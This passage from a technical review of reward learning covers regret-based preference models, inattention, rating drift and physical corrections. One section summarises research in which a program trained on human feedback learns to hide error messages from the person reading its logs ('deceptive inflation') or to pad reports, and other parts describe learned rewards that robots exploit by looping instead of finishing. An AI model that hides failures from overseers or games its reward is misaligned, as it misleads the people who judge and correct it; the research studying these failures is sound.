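Here V(s) is the most reward the robot could still collect from state s. A clip with lower regret is more likely to be preferred. This regret is a property of a clip and is different from the regret that measures how well a learner performs.

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1. One clip shows the robot taking two steps towards its goal and the other shows it taking two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. But the regrets are 0 and 4, because the second robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. The regret model therefore predicts that people pick the first clip 98 percent of the time.

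This difference can make the learner infer the wrong reward. In the rug example, suppose one of the two steps towards the door crosses a rug cell that the robot can't avoid from where it stands, while the steps away from the door are on bare floor. The regrets are still 0 and 4 for every value of w, so a person who judges by regret will nearly always pick the first clip, however much they mind the rug. But the partial returns are now −2 − w and −2, so a learner that assumes the person judges by partial return takes this choice as evidence that they hardly mind the rug. Its belief in w = 0 rises from 0.33 to 0.71, and in the next room it crosses the rug instead of taking the detour.

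Knox and colleagues also show that partial returns can leave out information that the robot needs, even if people do judge by them. A constant added to the reward for every step cancels when two clips are equally long, so a learner can't detect it by comparing them. If the true reward is −1 per step, the learner could infer +1. The robot would then avoid the goal for as long as possible to collect more reward. This can't happen if every trajectory has the same length, which may be why researchers often fix the length of a task.

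The second problem concerns chance. Suppose a gamble pays either a prize or −10 with equal probability, and declining it pays 0. Accepting is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 10. A person who judges by partial return and never errs prefers winning to declining and declining to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. If they judge the decision instead, then when the prize is 11 they prefer both the winning and the losing clip to declining, and when it is 9 they prefer declining to both. To measure decisions, Knox and colleagues replace the outcome of each action with its expected value Q. The same change stopped a demonstrator's bad luck from misleading the learner.

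To test the two models on people, the researchers recruited participants online to judge clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van earned 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and lost a small amount for each move. The researchers taught everyone these rewards as amounts of money, then had each participant compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Participants could also answer "same", which counted as half a vote for each clip, or "can't tell", which the researchers discarded. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

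Each model's score was its average loss, where the loss on an answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Lower is better, and a coin toss scores 0.69. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret 0.57, equivalent to typical probabilities of 54 and 57 percent for the actual answer. Regret fit people's answers better, but neither model predicted individual answers well. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to favour the clip that improved the van's position more.

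With about 180 preferences or more, both models led to near-optimal driving. With between 18 and 90, the regret model did so more often. The comparison was not biased against the partial return model, because the researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help it. Without those pairs, it did worse than random driving. All the preferences came from one small grid where people already knew the rewards, and people may judge differently when they have to rely on their own wishes.

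The choice set is correct in this case, but the grounding and the choice rule are both wrong. The person treats a clip as the beginning of a longer trajectory, while the learner scores it as if everything stopped at the last frame. The choice rule uses the total reward instead of the shortfall from the best possible. If both clips start in the same place, V(start) cancels and correcting the grounding is enough. If they also both run to the end of the task and nothing happens by chance, the two models agree exactly, which is why this problem didn't arise when the person compared the complete routes A and B.

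A drawback of using regret is that it brings back an implicit choice set. V is the value of the best continuation, so the model assumes the person knows that continuation. Someone with w = 4 who has never heard of route C will see no fault in the first steps of route B, though the formula already gives those steps a regret of 2. Knox and colleagues deliberately chose a task where people would struggle to find the best route, and regret still fitted better, so the assumption doesn't have to hold exactly.

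*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) may explain why methods based on partial return have worked so well even if people judge by regret. In this second paper, Knox and colleagues found that a flexible enough learner will, in effect, learn the advantage of each action. This is Q minus V, or how much worse the action is than the best one available. The best action in every state has an advantage of exactly zero, so a robot that mistakes advantages for rewards can do no better than take the best action each time, and the mistake is harmless. Estimation errors can spoil this result if the best action in some state no longer scores zero. For instance, if a loop back to the same state has a positive total, the robot could gain by repeating it. Knox and colleagues recommend taking the action with the highest learned advantage, which also makes reinforcement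 learning unnecessary.

This doesn't help the learner in the rug example, because its only unknown is w and it cannot represent the idea that moving towards the door is good. Advantages also describe actions in a particular room, so they are less useful than w when the robot enters a new one.

More recent work applies regret to language models. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, consider people who compare partly finished chains of reasoning. Neither chain may have earned any reward yet, so the person has to imagine how each will continue, and someone who expects a bad continuation may prefer the other chain. Kim and colleagues therefore don't assume that the best continuation follows. They define the regret of a step as

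> V(text so far, continued as well as possible) − Q(this step, continued by the model that wrote the text)

and train the language model directly on preferences scored this way. They report consistent gains over other training methods on mathematical reasoning and on human preference data. This is only indirect evidence about how people judge, because a training method can do better for other reasons.

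Another approach is to ask people to judge in the way the learner assumes. One experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) changed only the wording of the question. Wording that favoured partial return moved people's answers slightly towards that model, but wording that favoured regret had no significant effect.

### Differences that people miss

A person who sees two complete trajectories may still not examine everything in them. As a result, people's choices may split almost evenly even when one trajectory is much better than the other. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models this difficulty, which also arises when people compare two long proofs.

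The fault lies in the choice rule, which uses the same β for every question. Xing gives each question z its own coefficient and adds a default η:

> P(option 1 over option 0) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(η + β_z · (r₁ − r₀))))

β_z measures how much attention the difference receives. η covers tendencies unrelated to it, such as favouring the option on the left or the one with tidier formatting. The formula comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people gather information only as long as it is worth the effort. If information costs κ per unit, the theory gives β = 1/κ. Xing uses the theory as motivation, since the derivation is exact only under particular conditions.

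If attention is the same for every question and there are no defaults, the learner recovers the right ranking. If attention varies, it may not, even when most people answer every question correctly. Xing shows this with three options, which could be a good, a fair and a poor answer worth 2, 1 and 0:

| Comparison | True difference | β_z | Share who pick the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good against fair | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
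| Good against poor | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| Fair against poor | 1 | 2.0 | 88% |

Suppose the learner asks all three questions equally often. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are then about 0.98 for the good answer, 1.11 for the fair one and 0 for the poor one. The fair answer ranks first because the fit matches each answer's average share of wins, which is 64 percent for the fair answer and 60 percent for the good one. The fair answer's share is higher because it beats the poor one so often. More data would only make the learner more certain of this wrong ranking.

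A more complicated model of the person can't solve this by itself. Xing proves that for any set of rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults would produce exactly the observed answers. Even without defaults, the answers depend only on the product of β_z and the reward difference, as with the reliability σ in Liu and colleagues' model. Here, the unknown β_z also changes from question to question.

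The learner therefore needs some other evidence of attention, and Xing suggests response times. In an existing dataset, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true difference in closeness for every choice. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. One response time carried only 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, but one answer carried almost none. The fitted β ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across people, which supports the claim that it varies. People also tended to pick the bar they had looked at longer, though they may have looked longer because they were already inclined to pick it.

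Everything that mattered in the bar task was visible at a glance, so these results don't show that response times can expose a hidden difference. Someone who overlooks an error in a long answer may respond quickly, as they would if the choice were easy. Xing also suggests helping people notice more, for instance with tools for checking answers. This would raise β_z itself, and it is the safer fix if the tools can find the errors.

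### Events that people cannot see

Even an attentive person can misjudge a comparison when important events happen out of sight, as when the robot claw placed itself between the camera and the object. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem as an error in the grounding. The person sees only observations, such as videos or logs, forms a belief about which trajectories could have produced each one, and compares the expected rewards under those beliefs. The correct grounding maps each observation to this belief, which is a distribution over trajectories. A learner that uses the identity grounding assumes that the person saw everything.

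Suppose a person with w = 4 compares recordings of routes A and C, but the camera misses the middle of route A. They think there is an 80 percent chance that the robot stayed on bare floor there and a 20 percent chance that it crossed three rug cells. The expected reward of A is then −4 − 0.2 × 12 = −6.4, compared with −8 for C, so they will probably pick A. With the identity grounding, the learner then assigns probability 0.72 to w = 0, 0.28 to w = 1.5 and about 0.0002 to the true value, w = 4. With the correct grounding, the learner averages the reward before applying the exponential, as with the gamble, and the probabilities are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. It learns very little from the choice, but it avoids the serious mistake of almost ruling out the true value.

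Training on the wrong reward makes the problem worse, because it favours behaviour that looks good to the person. Lang and colleagues give the example of a program that installs two software packages while the person reads the log. The program can suppress error messages. If the second package is missing from the log, the person may think that the program never tried to install it, or that the installation failed and the program hid the error. Unless they suspect a hidden error strongly enough, they prefer this log to one with an error message, and the program learns to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the person overestimates the behaviour by more than they would have overestimated the best behaviour, and it scores higher as a result.

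Too much suspicion causes a different failure. In their other example, a successful installation normally leaves no trace in the log. A sceptical person assumes that the program skipped it, so the program learns to print long reports that the person would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, since the program gives up true reward to avoid being underestimated. They prove a result for cases where each state always produces the same observation. If a policy is best under the learned reward but not under the true one, it must show at least one of these two failures when compared with a policy that is best under the true reward but scores lower under the learned one.

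This can be fixed by including the person's beliefs in the model. Lang and colleagues tested this in four versions of the two examples, using a simulated person whose beliefs the learner knew. The usual method never found the best policy, while the corrected method found it in three versions. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the person's answers were also consistent with worse policies. The same ambiguity caused the corrected method to fail in the fourth version. There, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the program was suppressing errors, so the learner can infer only the average value of these two outcomes from the person's answers. It could give suppression an extremely high reward and still predict every answer correctly.

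If the answers determine the reward, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in what the learner infers. But researchers still have to find out what those beliefs are, and in a complicated environment people don't form a belief about every detail. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what people expect about the features that affect the reward. Researchers could also collect some comparisons in which people see everything, or let people ask the program what happened, which works only if the program answers truthfully.

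### Preferences that no single reward fits

Every method so far assumes that a single reward function produces the answers. This assumption can fail when comparisons come from many people, even if each person is consistent. Suppose one person ranks the three routes, from best to worst, as A, B, C, another as B, C, A, and a third as C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can match all three majorities, which form what social choice theorists call a Condorcet cycle.

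Differences in w alone can't produce this cycle, because the third person has to like C best and B least, and no value of w gives that order. They must also care about something else, such as the robot passing in front of the television on route B. The choice set and the grounding are both correct here. The error is in the choice rule, which uses one r for everybody, and changing β can't fix it.

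Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, ask how this problem depends on the way a learner describes its options. A language model's reward function usually turns each answer into a list of numbers and computes the score from that list. If the list is short, different answers may look identical and must get the same score. If it is longer, the learner can tell more answers apart but may face more cycles. Dong and colleagues prove that the gap between the learner's loss and the lowest possible loss is the sum of two parts:

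> excess loss = embedding loss (from answers that look identical) + agreement cost (from preferences that no single reward fits)

In experiments with synthetic data and three real datasets, lengthening the list lowered the first part and raised the second, and their total was often smallest at an intermediate length. The paper concludes that a richer description can make a reward model worse.

A shorter list hides the disagreement without resolving it, though. In the cycle of routes, a single reward does best by scoring all three equally and predicting an even split every time, which loses 0.08 bits per comparison. If the learner can't tell A from C, the scores and the loss stay the same, but all of the loss now counts as embedding loss. In general, a flexible scoring function can always ignore extra detail, so with enough data a richer description shouldn't worsen the best achievable fit.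 The advantage of an intermediate length presumably comes from limited data or imperfect training. It is useful for choosing the size of a model, but it doesn't solve the problem of conflicting preferences.

Real cycles may also be mild. Xing looked for them in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Any set of scores would leave at least 4.2 percent of the variation in the voting patterns, measured in log odds, unexplained. Random sampling alone would leave 2.5 percent on average, and would produce a result this high less than 1 percent of the time. But the best set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits per vote, about a twenty-fourth of the loss in the cycle of routes. Ties made up 31 percent of the original votes, and when Xing counted each one as half a win for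 both models, the evidence for cycles weakened to p = 0.06. The votes also combine many people and questions, so they can't be used to tell whether the cycles come from inattention or disagreement.

Some researchers replace the single reward with estimates of how often people prefer each answer to each of the others. They then look for a strategy that no alternative beats more than half the time. For the three routes, this strategy picks each one a third of the time. It also corrects the ranking of the good, fair and poor answers, because a majority prefers the good answer to each of the others. But it would fail if most people missed a subtle error, because the majority would then prefer the worse answer.

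## Ratings, praise and punishment

A rating gives a single trajectory a number, and praise and punishment do the same with only two values. Unlike a comparison, these scores can show whether a person liked both of two trajectories or neither. A learner can treat a score as a measurement of the reward, or as a choice among the scores the person could have given.

### A score as a measurement

If scores are measurements, the learner looks for the reward function whose values lie closest to them:

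> loss = average of (score − r(ξ))² over the rated trajectories ξ

Ratings can be very informative. Route B has a reward of −6 − w, so a score of −10 would reveal that w = 4. People don't rate routes in units of steps, though. Someone with w = 4 might instead give A, B and C scores of 2, 8 and 10 out of 10. The gap between A and B is then three times the gap between B and C. Only w = 4 produces that ratio, so the learner can infer w even if it doesn't know what a point is worth or where zero lies.

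This works only if a point is worth the same amount of reward everywhere on the scale. Otherwise, the scores give only the order C, B, A, which is the same for every w above 2. The scale also has to stay the same from one rating to the next, and different people have to use it in the same way. Suppose a stricter person, also with w = 4, would give the routes 1, 4 and 5. If the generous person rates only B and the strict one rates only C, the learner gets an 8 for B and a 5 for C, and wrongly ranks B higher.

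Where the rating scale puts zero can matter too. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* fits the total of the predicted rewards in a clip to a score from 1 to 10. Because every score is positive, the average step gets a positive reward. In a task that ends when the robot reaches its goal, the robot could then collect more reward by never finishing. Knox and colleagues found the same danger in comparisons of equally long clips, which can't determine whether a constant has been added to every step's reward. Ratings do determine this constant, but its value depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers for the scale.

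The simulated people in that paper satisfy the equal-interval assumption because the program divides the range of total rewards into ten bins of equal width and gives each bin a score. The experiments therefore don't test what happens when real people space their scores unevenly.

### A score as a choice

The same paper has an appendix that describes ratings as reward-rational choices. Each option is a pair, the rated trajectory and a possible score, and the grounding maps every pair to that trajectory. With ten possible scores, the basic choice rule gives

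> P(score) = exp(β · r(ξ)) / (10 × exp(β · r(ξ))) = 1/10

The reward cancels out, so ratings of 1 and 10 are equally likely whatever the person thinks of the trajectory, and the learner can infer nothing about the reward from either.

The appendix also lists the constraint that each kind of feedback places on the reward. For ratings it is r(ξ) = score, which doesn't follow from the choice rule. For a person who never errs, the rule requires only that the chosen option's trajectory is at least as good as the others. Here that means r(ξ) ≥ r(ξ), which every reward function satisfies. The information about the reward comes from the equality, which is the measurement assumption again. This doesn't affect the experiments, because they fit ratings by squared error and use the choice rule only for relative feedback such as comparisons.

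We can write a choice rule that works by supposing that people prefer accurate scores:

> P(score) ∝ exp(−β · (score − r(ξ))²)

If the scale is continuous and unbounded, the most likely reward function under this rule is the one that minimises the squared error. But the person is maximising the accuracy of their report, not the reward of a trajectory. No score leads to a better trajectory than another, so this isn't a reward-rational choice as Jeon and colleagues defined it.

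For a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the learner can instead assume that the person has a threshold t and tends to approve of anything above it:

> P(thumbs-up) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(ξ) − t)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model with an imaginary second option worth t, a threshold that must be chosen or estimated. It puts ratings and comparisons on the same scale, so a learner can use both. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) similarly assumes that each item has a single value that produces both kinds of answer. The paper notes that ratings can be cheaper and easier to give but distinguish poorly between items of similar value, while the usefulness of comparisons depends heavily on which items the learner pairs.

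### Punishment and the expected trajectory

Under Jeon and colleagues' grounding, in which punishment stands for the trajectory the person expected, that trajectory's reward acts as the threshold:

> P(punishment) = exp(β · r(expected)) / (exp(β · r(expected)) + exp(β · r(carried out)))

Treating the person's feedback as literal reward instead can lead a robot to repeat a cycle of actions without finishing the task. Suppose the person gives +1 for each step towards the door and −0.5 for each step back. A robot that steps forwards and backwards forever gains 0.5 each cycle. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, cite earlier studies in which feedback used as reward often produced such cycles.

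In the rug example, suppose the robot takes route B and the person punishes it. The learner has never seen the expected route, so it has to guess, and its conclusion depends almost entirely on that guess:

| Expected route | Belief in w = 0 | Belief in w = 1.5 | Belief in w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| A | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.002 |

If the person expected C, they are complaining that the robot crossed the rug at all. If they expected A, they are complaining that it took two extra steps to avoid most of the rug. In the next room, the robot takes the detour if it inferred that the person expected C, and crosses four rug cells if it inferred that they expected A. A learner that wrongly assumes A therefore leaves a person with w = 4 worse off by nine steps' worth of reward, the same loss as with the learner that thought its demonstrator knew route C.

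The learner could assume that people expect the route they like best. Punishment then shows only that B isn't that route, and the beliefs become 0.39, 0.22 and 0.39. Praise for B would be more useful, giving 0.16, 0.68 and 0.16, about the same as a demonstration of B.

When the robot does exactly what the person expected, praise and punishment correspond to the same trajectory, so the model predicts that the person will punish the robot half the time. Real people would more likely say nothing, but silence isn't in the choice set.

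### The same step, praised or punished

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people's feedback depends on how well the learner has been doing. Online participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told each participant that the dog was bad, alright or good at the task at the start, and showed them how it behaved. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a roundabout route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path.

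After each step, participants moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels that ranged from treats to a mild electric shock. The dog went through the task three times and ignored the feedback. In the first two rounds it behaved as described, and in the third it always took the alright route. The researchers compared the feedback on the first step of that third round, which was the same for everyone:

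| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step if the dog had been bad and to punish it otherwise. The bad condition differed significantly from each of the others, which did not differ significantly from one another.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback reflects an action's advantage, which is its long-run value minus the average value of what the learner does now. Suppose three actions have long-run values of 0, 1 and 2. Feedback on the middle one would be +1 for a learner that always takes the worst action and −1 for a learner that always takes the best. Once the learner has adopted an action, that action's advantage falls to zero. This would explain why trainers give less feedback as learning goes on, though they may also get tired.

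The alright dog doesn't fit this account well. In the third round it behaved as it had before, so the advantage was zero, yet people clearly punished it. They may have expected it to improve after two rounds of training. If so, the standard lies somewhere between what the learner does now and what the person wants, and a reward learner can't infer it from the learner's behaviour alone.

If a person's standard shifts between ratings, a learner can infer the opposite of what the person prefers. Suppose a person with w = 4 scores each route by how much it improves on the one before. The robot takes A, then B, then C twice. B scores +6, while C scores +2 the first time and 0 the second. A learner that treats each score as a measurement of the route itself gives B an average of 6 and C an average of 1, although the person prefers C. Under this reading, w = 0 fits best of the three candidates.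 If the learner instead treats each score as a difference from the previous route, the +6 and the +2 both give w = 4.

MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, uses each score as an estimate of the advantage and adjusts the policy directly, without inferring a reward. They used it to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours. They also report that TAMER, an older method that assumes feedback doesn't depend on the current policy, can unlearn good behaviour when the trainer stops praising it.

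*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* considered simulating raters who score behavior relative to an expert's expected performance. In its locomotion tasks, these scores closely followed the total reward, because an expert's expected performance is about the same from almost any state. The main experiments therefore use total reward, and their simulated raters never adjust to the learner.

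### Scales that drift and differ

*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) looks at rating standards that shift during a session. It uses recordings of 50 people who scored game-playing programs continuously for five to ten minutes per game. Ji and Chen suspected that people reward exploration early on and later expect the program to head for its goal. They plotted one person's scores and found that similar clips often had very different ones. But the plots don't show when the person gave each score, so readers can't tell a drifting standard from ordinary noise.

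The proposed remedy treats a score as the reward plus a standard that changes slowly:

> score at time t = r(ξ) + d(t)

The drift d hardly changes within a few seconds, so it cancels when the learner subtracts one score from another. Ji and Chen take ten consecutive clips, about five seconds of play, and turn their scores into 45 comparisons. A difference smaller than 5 percent of the range counts as a tie. When the feedback was good, reward models trained on these comparisons guided the programs better than models fitted to the raw scores. Combining the models of all 50 people also helped with poorer feedback. The conversion also makes many training examples out of each score, so the improvement may not come only from removing drift.

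People also differ in how they divide up a scale. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants each used between 4 and 12 rating classes to sort robot trajectories, and some put only one trajectory in a class. They often gave different ratings to trajectories that the task's own reward function scored about the same. The paper suggests that participants had preferences that this function leaves out, but inconsistent rating would produce the same pattern.

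Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, show that one person's ratings can be inconsistent. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a dataset of scored chatbot answers, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. That is an extreme case, but the dataset also had 683 pairs of identical or nearly identical exchanges in which the same person rated both, and in 20 percent of those pairs the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In a second dataset, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, 17 percent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

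These errors may not average out. In the harm dataset, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher, and removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of requests. Part of this could be an artefact, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the least consistent raters improves the learned reward. A consistent rater can also mislead the learner, for instance by taking "helpful" to mean informative when others take it to mean comforting.

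### Do ratings and comparisons agree?

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people sometimes choose one option over another but rate the other higher. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, looked for this in judgments of language-model answers. They collected scores from 1 to 7 for single answers and, separately, comparisons of the same answers. The scores and comparisons agreed on only 40.6 percent of 500 pairs.

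Ties account for most of the disagreement. In 45 percent of pairs, people treated the answers as equal in one format but not in the other. They favoured a different answer in each format in only 14 percent of pairs. When people picked a winner in both formats, they picked the same one 66 percent of the time.

That figure is less alarming given how often people change their answers when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants who judged the same pair in two sessions preferred the same answer in 68 percent of 75 cases. The rate was 74 percent if they had first called one answer much better and 59 percent if they had called it slightly better. The 68 percent is only roughly comparable with the earlier figure because the tasks and the treatment of ties differ, but much of the disagreement between formats may be ordinary inconsistency.

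Ratings and comparisons agree much more when people can see both answers while they rate. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators scored two answers to the same prompt, then said which was better and by how much. After the researchers removed outlying judgments, strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. Even so, people consistently preferred one answer in 45.5 percent of pairs with equal scores, so comparisons picked up differences that a five-point scale missed. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), the majority's comparisons matched the order of the ratings for every pair, but many of those pairs had very different ratings.

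Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on both kinds of data and tested how often each model preferred the better of two answers on a benchmark called RewardBench:

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores, by squared error | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, by the plain Bradley–Terry model | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Scores first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

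A further adjustment raised the last result to 94.1. Scores beat plain comparisons, but most of that lead disappeared once the comparisons included how much better an answer was. This suggests the advantage came from knowing the size of the difference between answers rather than from rating them one at a time. In early tests, Wang and colleagues also tried turning the scores into comparisons and got relatively poor results. Ji and Chen's conversion helped because it removed the effect of a changing standard on live scores, but converting the scores here mainly discarded information.

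A reward model can score better when it is tested with the same kind of feedback it was trained on. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both given by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people judged the results by comparison, the comparison-trained model raised the share of wins against a reference system by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people gave ratings instead, the comparison-trained model gained 4.3 points and the rating-trained model gained 5. The rating-trained model's lead in the second test is too small to mean much, but switching to ratings removed most of the comparison-trained model's advantage.

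## Corrections and stop signals

People rate a robot's behavior after it has finished, but they can also step in while it is moving, by pushing it onto a different path or switching it off. The learner has to work out which trajectory each of these acts stands for, because neither is itself a trajectory and the identity grounding used for demonstrations doesn't apply. The choice set for a push is also implicit, because the learner doesn't observe the other pushes the person could have given.

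### Which route a push stands for

Suppose the robot sets out on route A, where the first three steps land on rug cells and the fourth reaches the door. After the first step, the person pushes the robot sideways onto bare floor. The learner has recorded one change of position at one moment, and at least two complete routes fit it. The robot could continue alongside the rug until it is level with the door, which gives route B. Or it could go around one rug cell and return to its planned line. This local detour, route D, has six steps and two rug cells.

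If the alternative was not to push and to leave the robot on A, the learner's beliefs at β = 1 become:

| The push stands for | Belief in w = 0 | Belief in w = 1.5 | Belief in w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route B | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Route D | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.64 |

Both routes add two steps, but B avoids two rug cells and D only one. Someone who wanted D must mind each cell more.

Jeon and colleagues choose between such routes with a general rule. They look for the trajectory closest to the robot's own that has the same start and end and passes through the point the person pushed the robot to. The solution is

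> ψ(Δq) = ξ_R + A⁻¹ · (λ, 0, …, Δq, …, 0, γ)

Here ξ_R is the robot's planned trajectory and Δq is the change in position. The list in brackets has one entry for each moment. All entries are zero except the push and the two ends, where λ and γ hold the start and end in place. The matrix A defines what "closest" means, and its inverse spreads the push over the moments before and after it.

Take a path with five points and push the middle one up by one unit. If A is the identity matrix, only that point moves, and the five shifts are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. If A penalises sudden differences between neighbouring shifts, they become 0, ½, 1, ½, 0. (In general the learner also has to rescale the middle entry so that the pushed point moves by exactly Δq, which the formula leaves out.)

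Jeon and colleagues credit this way of spreading a push to earlier work by Dylan Losey and Marcia O'Malley on bending a robot's path. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, used it as a grounding, so that the robot could learn a reward from the push. Their version starts from the force of the push:

> ξ_H = ξ_R + μ · A⁻¹ · U_H

U_H contains the force at the current moment and zeros at all other times, μ sets how far a given force bends the trajectory, and ξ_H is the trajectory the person is assumed to want.

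Bajcsy and colleagues treat this as a shortcut. In their full model, the person chooses each push by its long-run value Q, assuming the robot will act as well as possible afterwards. That model would settle the rug example. Once the robot is on bare floor, D takes as many steps as B and crosses more rug, so a robot acting as well as possible would never choose D. But computing Q takes too long while someone is holding the arm.

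### How far to spread it

To learn from the push, Bajcsy and colleagues shift the reward weights by the difference in features:

> new weights = old weights + α · (features of ξ_H − features of ξ_R)

The number α sets the size of the shift. If w is the only unknown weight, this rule raises it twice as much for B as for D, because B avoids twice as many rug cells. In the table, however, the beliefs shifted more for D than for B. The quick rule ignores what the person gave up to avoid each cell, because it replaces the sum over all alternatives with the robot's own trajectory.

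Bajcsy and colleagues tested the rule with ten people and a robot arm carrying a cup. The arm tilted the cup, lifted it too high or moved it over a laptop, and the participants had to push the arm to make it behave as they had been shown. In one condition, the arm learned from each push and replanned immediately. In the other, it gave way to the push, then returned to its original path. Learning reduced the force people used, the time they spent pushing and the robot's errors, all with p < 0.0001. On a seven-point scale, people scored the learning robot 5.1 for understanding what they wanted, against 1.7 for the other, but found it no more predictable.

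The p-values are probably too small, because the test seems to treat 120 attempts by ten people as independent. The effects were large, though, and the study is good evidence that a robot should learn something from a push. It can't show that the bent trajectory was the right grounding, because the only comparison was with a robot that learned nothing. The learner also had only two features, speed and the one it had got wrong, so there were few ways to misread a push.

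In *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections*, Zhang and Dragan (2018) compared two ways of interpreting a correction. One moved only the corrected point, as some earlier work had done, and the other spread the change smoothly along the path. Twenty-six students gave a robot arm up to five corrections with each method. Smooth spreading led to better learned behaviour, clearly in one of the two environments and only marginally in the other. The students also said the smoothly corrected trajectory was closer to what they had in mind.

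Spreading a correction widely worked best in simulated rooms with few objects. In cluttered rooms, it often moved the path past other objects, and the learner made inferences about things the person hadn't meant to correct. Zhang and Dragan's learner needs a single A chosen in advance, and they suggest that future robots should learn it from the user.

### Better, best or complete

Even when the learner knows which trajectory a push stands for, it still has to decide what the person preferred that trajectory to. Suppose the push stands for B. The learner could read it in three ways:

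| Reading | Assumed choice set | Belief in w = 0 | Belief in w = 1.5 | Belief in w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the original | A, B | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Best of all possible pushes | A, B, D | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| A full demonstration | A, B, C, D | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.18 |

The first reading assumes only that the person pushed on purpose and that the result was an improvement. Jeon and colleagues recommend it when someone gives the robot a complete improved trajectory, and Larian and colleagues use it for all corrections.

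The second is Jeon and colleagues' model of a push, which also assumes that the person considered every other possible push and was strong and precise enough to give any of them. To compare the results, the person must also have known roughly how the robot would extend each push to a whole trajectory.

The demonstration reading treats the person as having chosen the entire route, including the parts they didn't touch. It compares B with route C, even though C starts in a different direction and no push after the first step could have produced it. As a result, the belief in w = 4 falls from 0.57 to 0.18, and in the next room the robot crosses the four rug cells instead of taking the detour. This reading can also attribute the robot's own choices to the person. A demonstration can provide evidence of how much the person values the destination, but a push can't, because every bent trajectory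 ends where the robot was already going. The first reading is therefore the safest default.

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) falls between the first two readings. Mehta and Losey train a neural network to score the corrected segment above the robot's original segment, and also above small random deformations of the correction. The deformations give the learner more comparisons to train on, but using them assumes that the person's correction was better than small variations of it, which may be false if their hand slipped.

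In simulations of a robot arm carrying coffee, the robot learned better from two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons than from six pieces of feedback of only one or two kinds. Corrections alone beat demonstrations alone, but this doesn't show that a correction contains more information, because the demonstrations were given all at once, while the learner retrained after each correction, so the next one could address whatever was still wrong.

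Mehta and Losey then asked fifteen people to teach a real robot arm one of three tasks, using Mehta and Losey's method and three others. Their method had significantly lower regret (compared with the best possible trajectory) than all three in one task and than two of them in the other two tasks. The methods also received different mixtures of feedback, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from the treatment of corrections. Two of the other methods allowed people to correct part of the motion, but nobody did. Corrections are useful once the robot is roughly right, but after two demonstrations it was still so far from the task that people preferred to demonstrate the whole thing again.

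A further simulation tested learning when the learner has no feature for what the person is correcting. One rival method's only feature was distance to the goal, so it treated every push as information about that distance, even when the simulated person was trying to keep a cup upright. Mehta and Losey's network did better on the cup and laptop tasks. When the learner had all the relevant features, the methods that relied on them did as well as the network or better.

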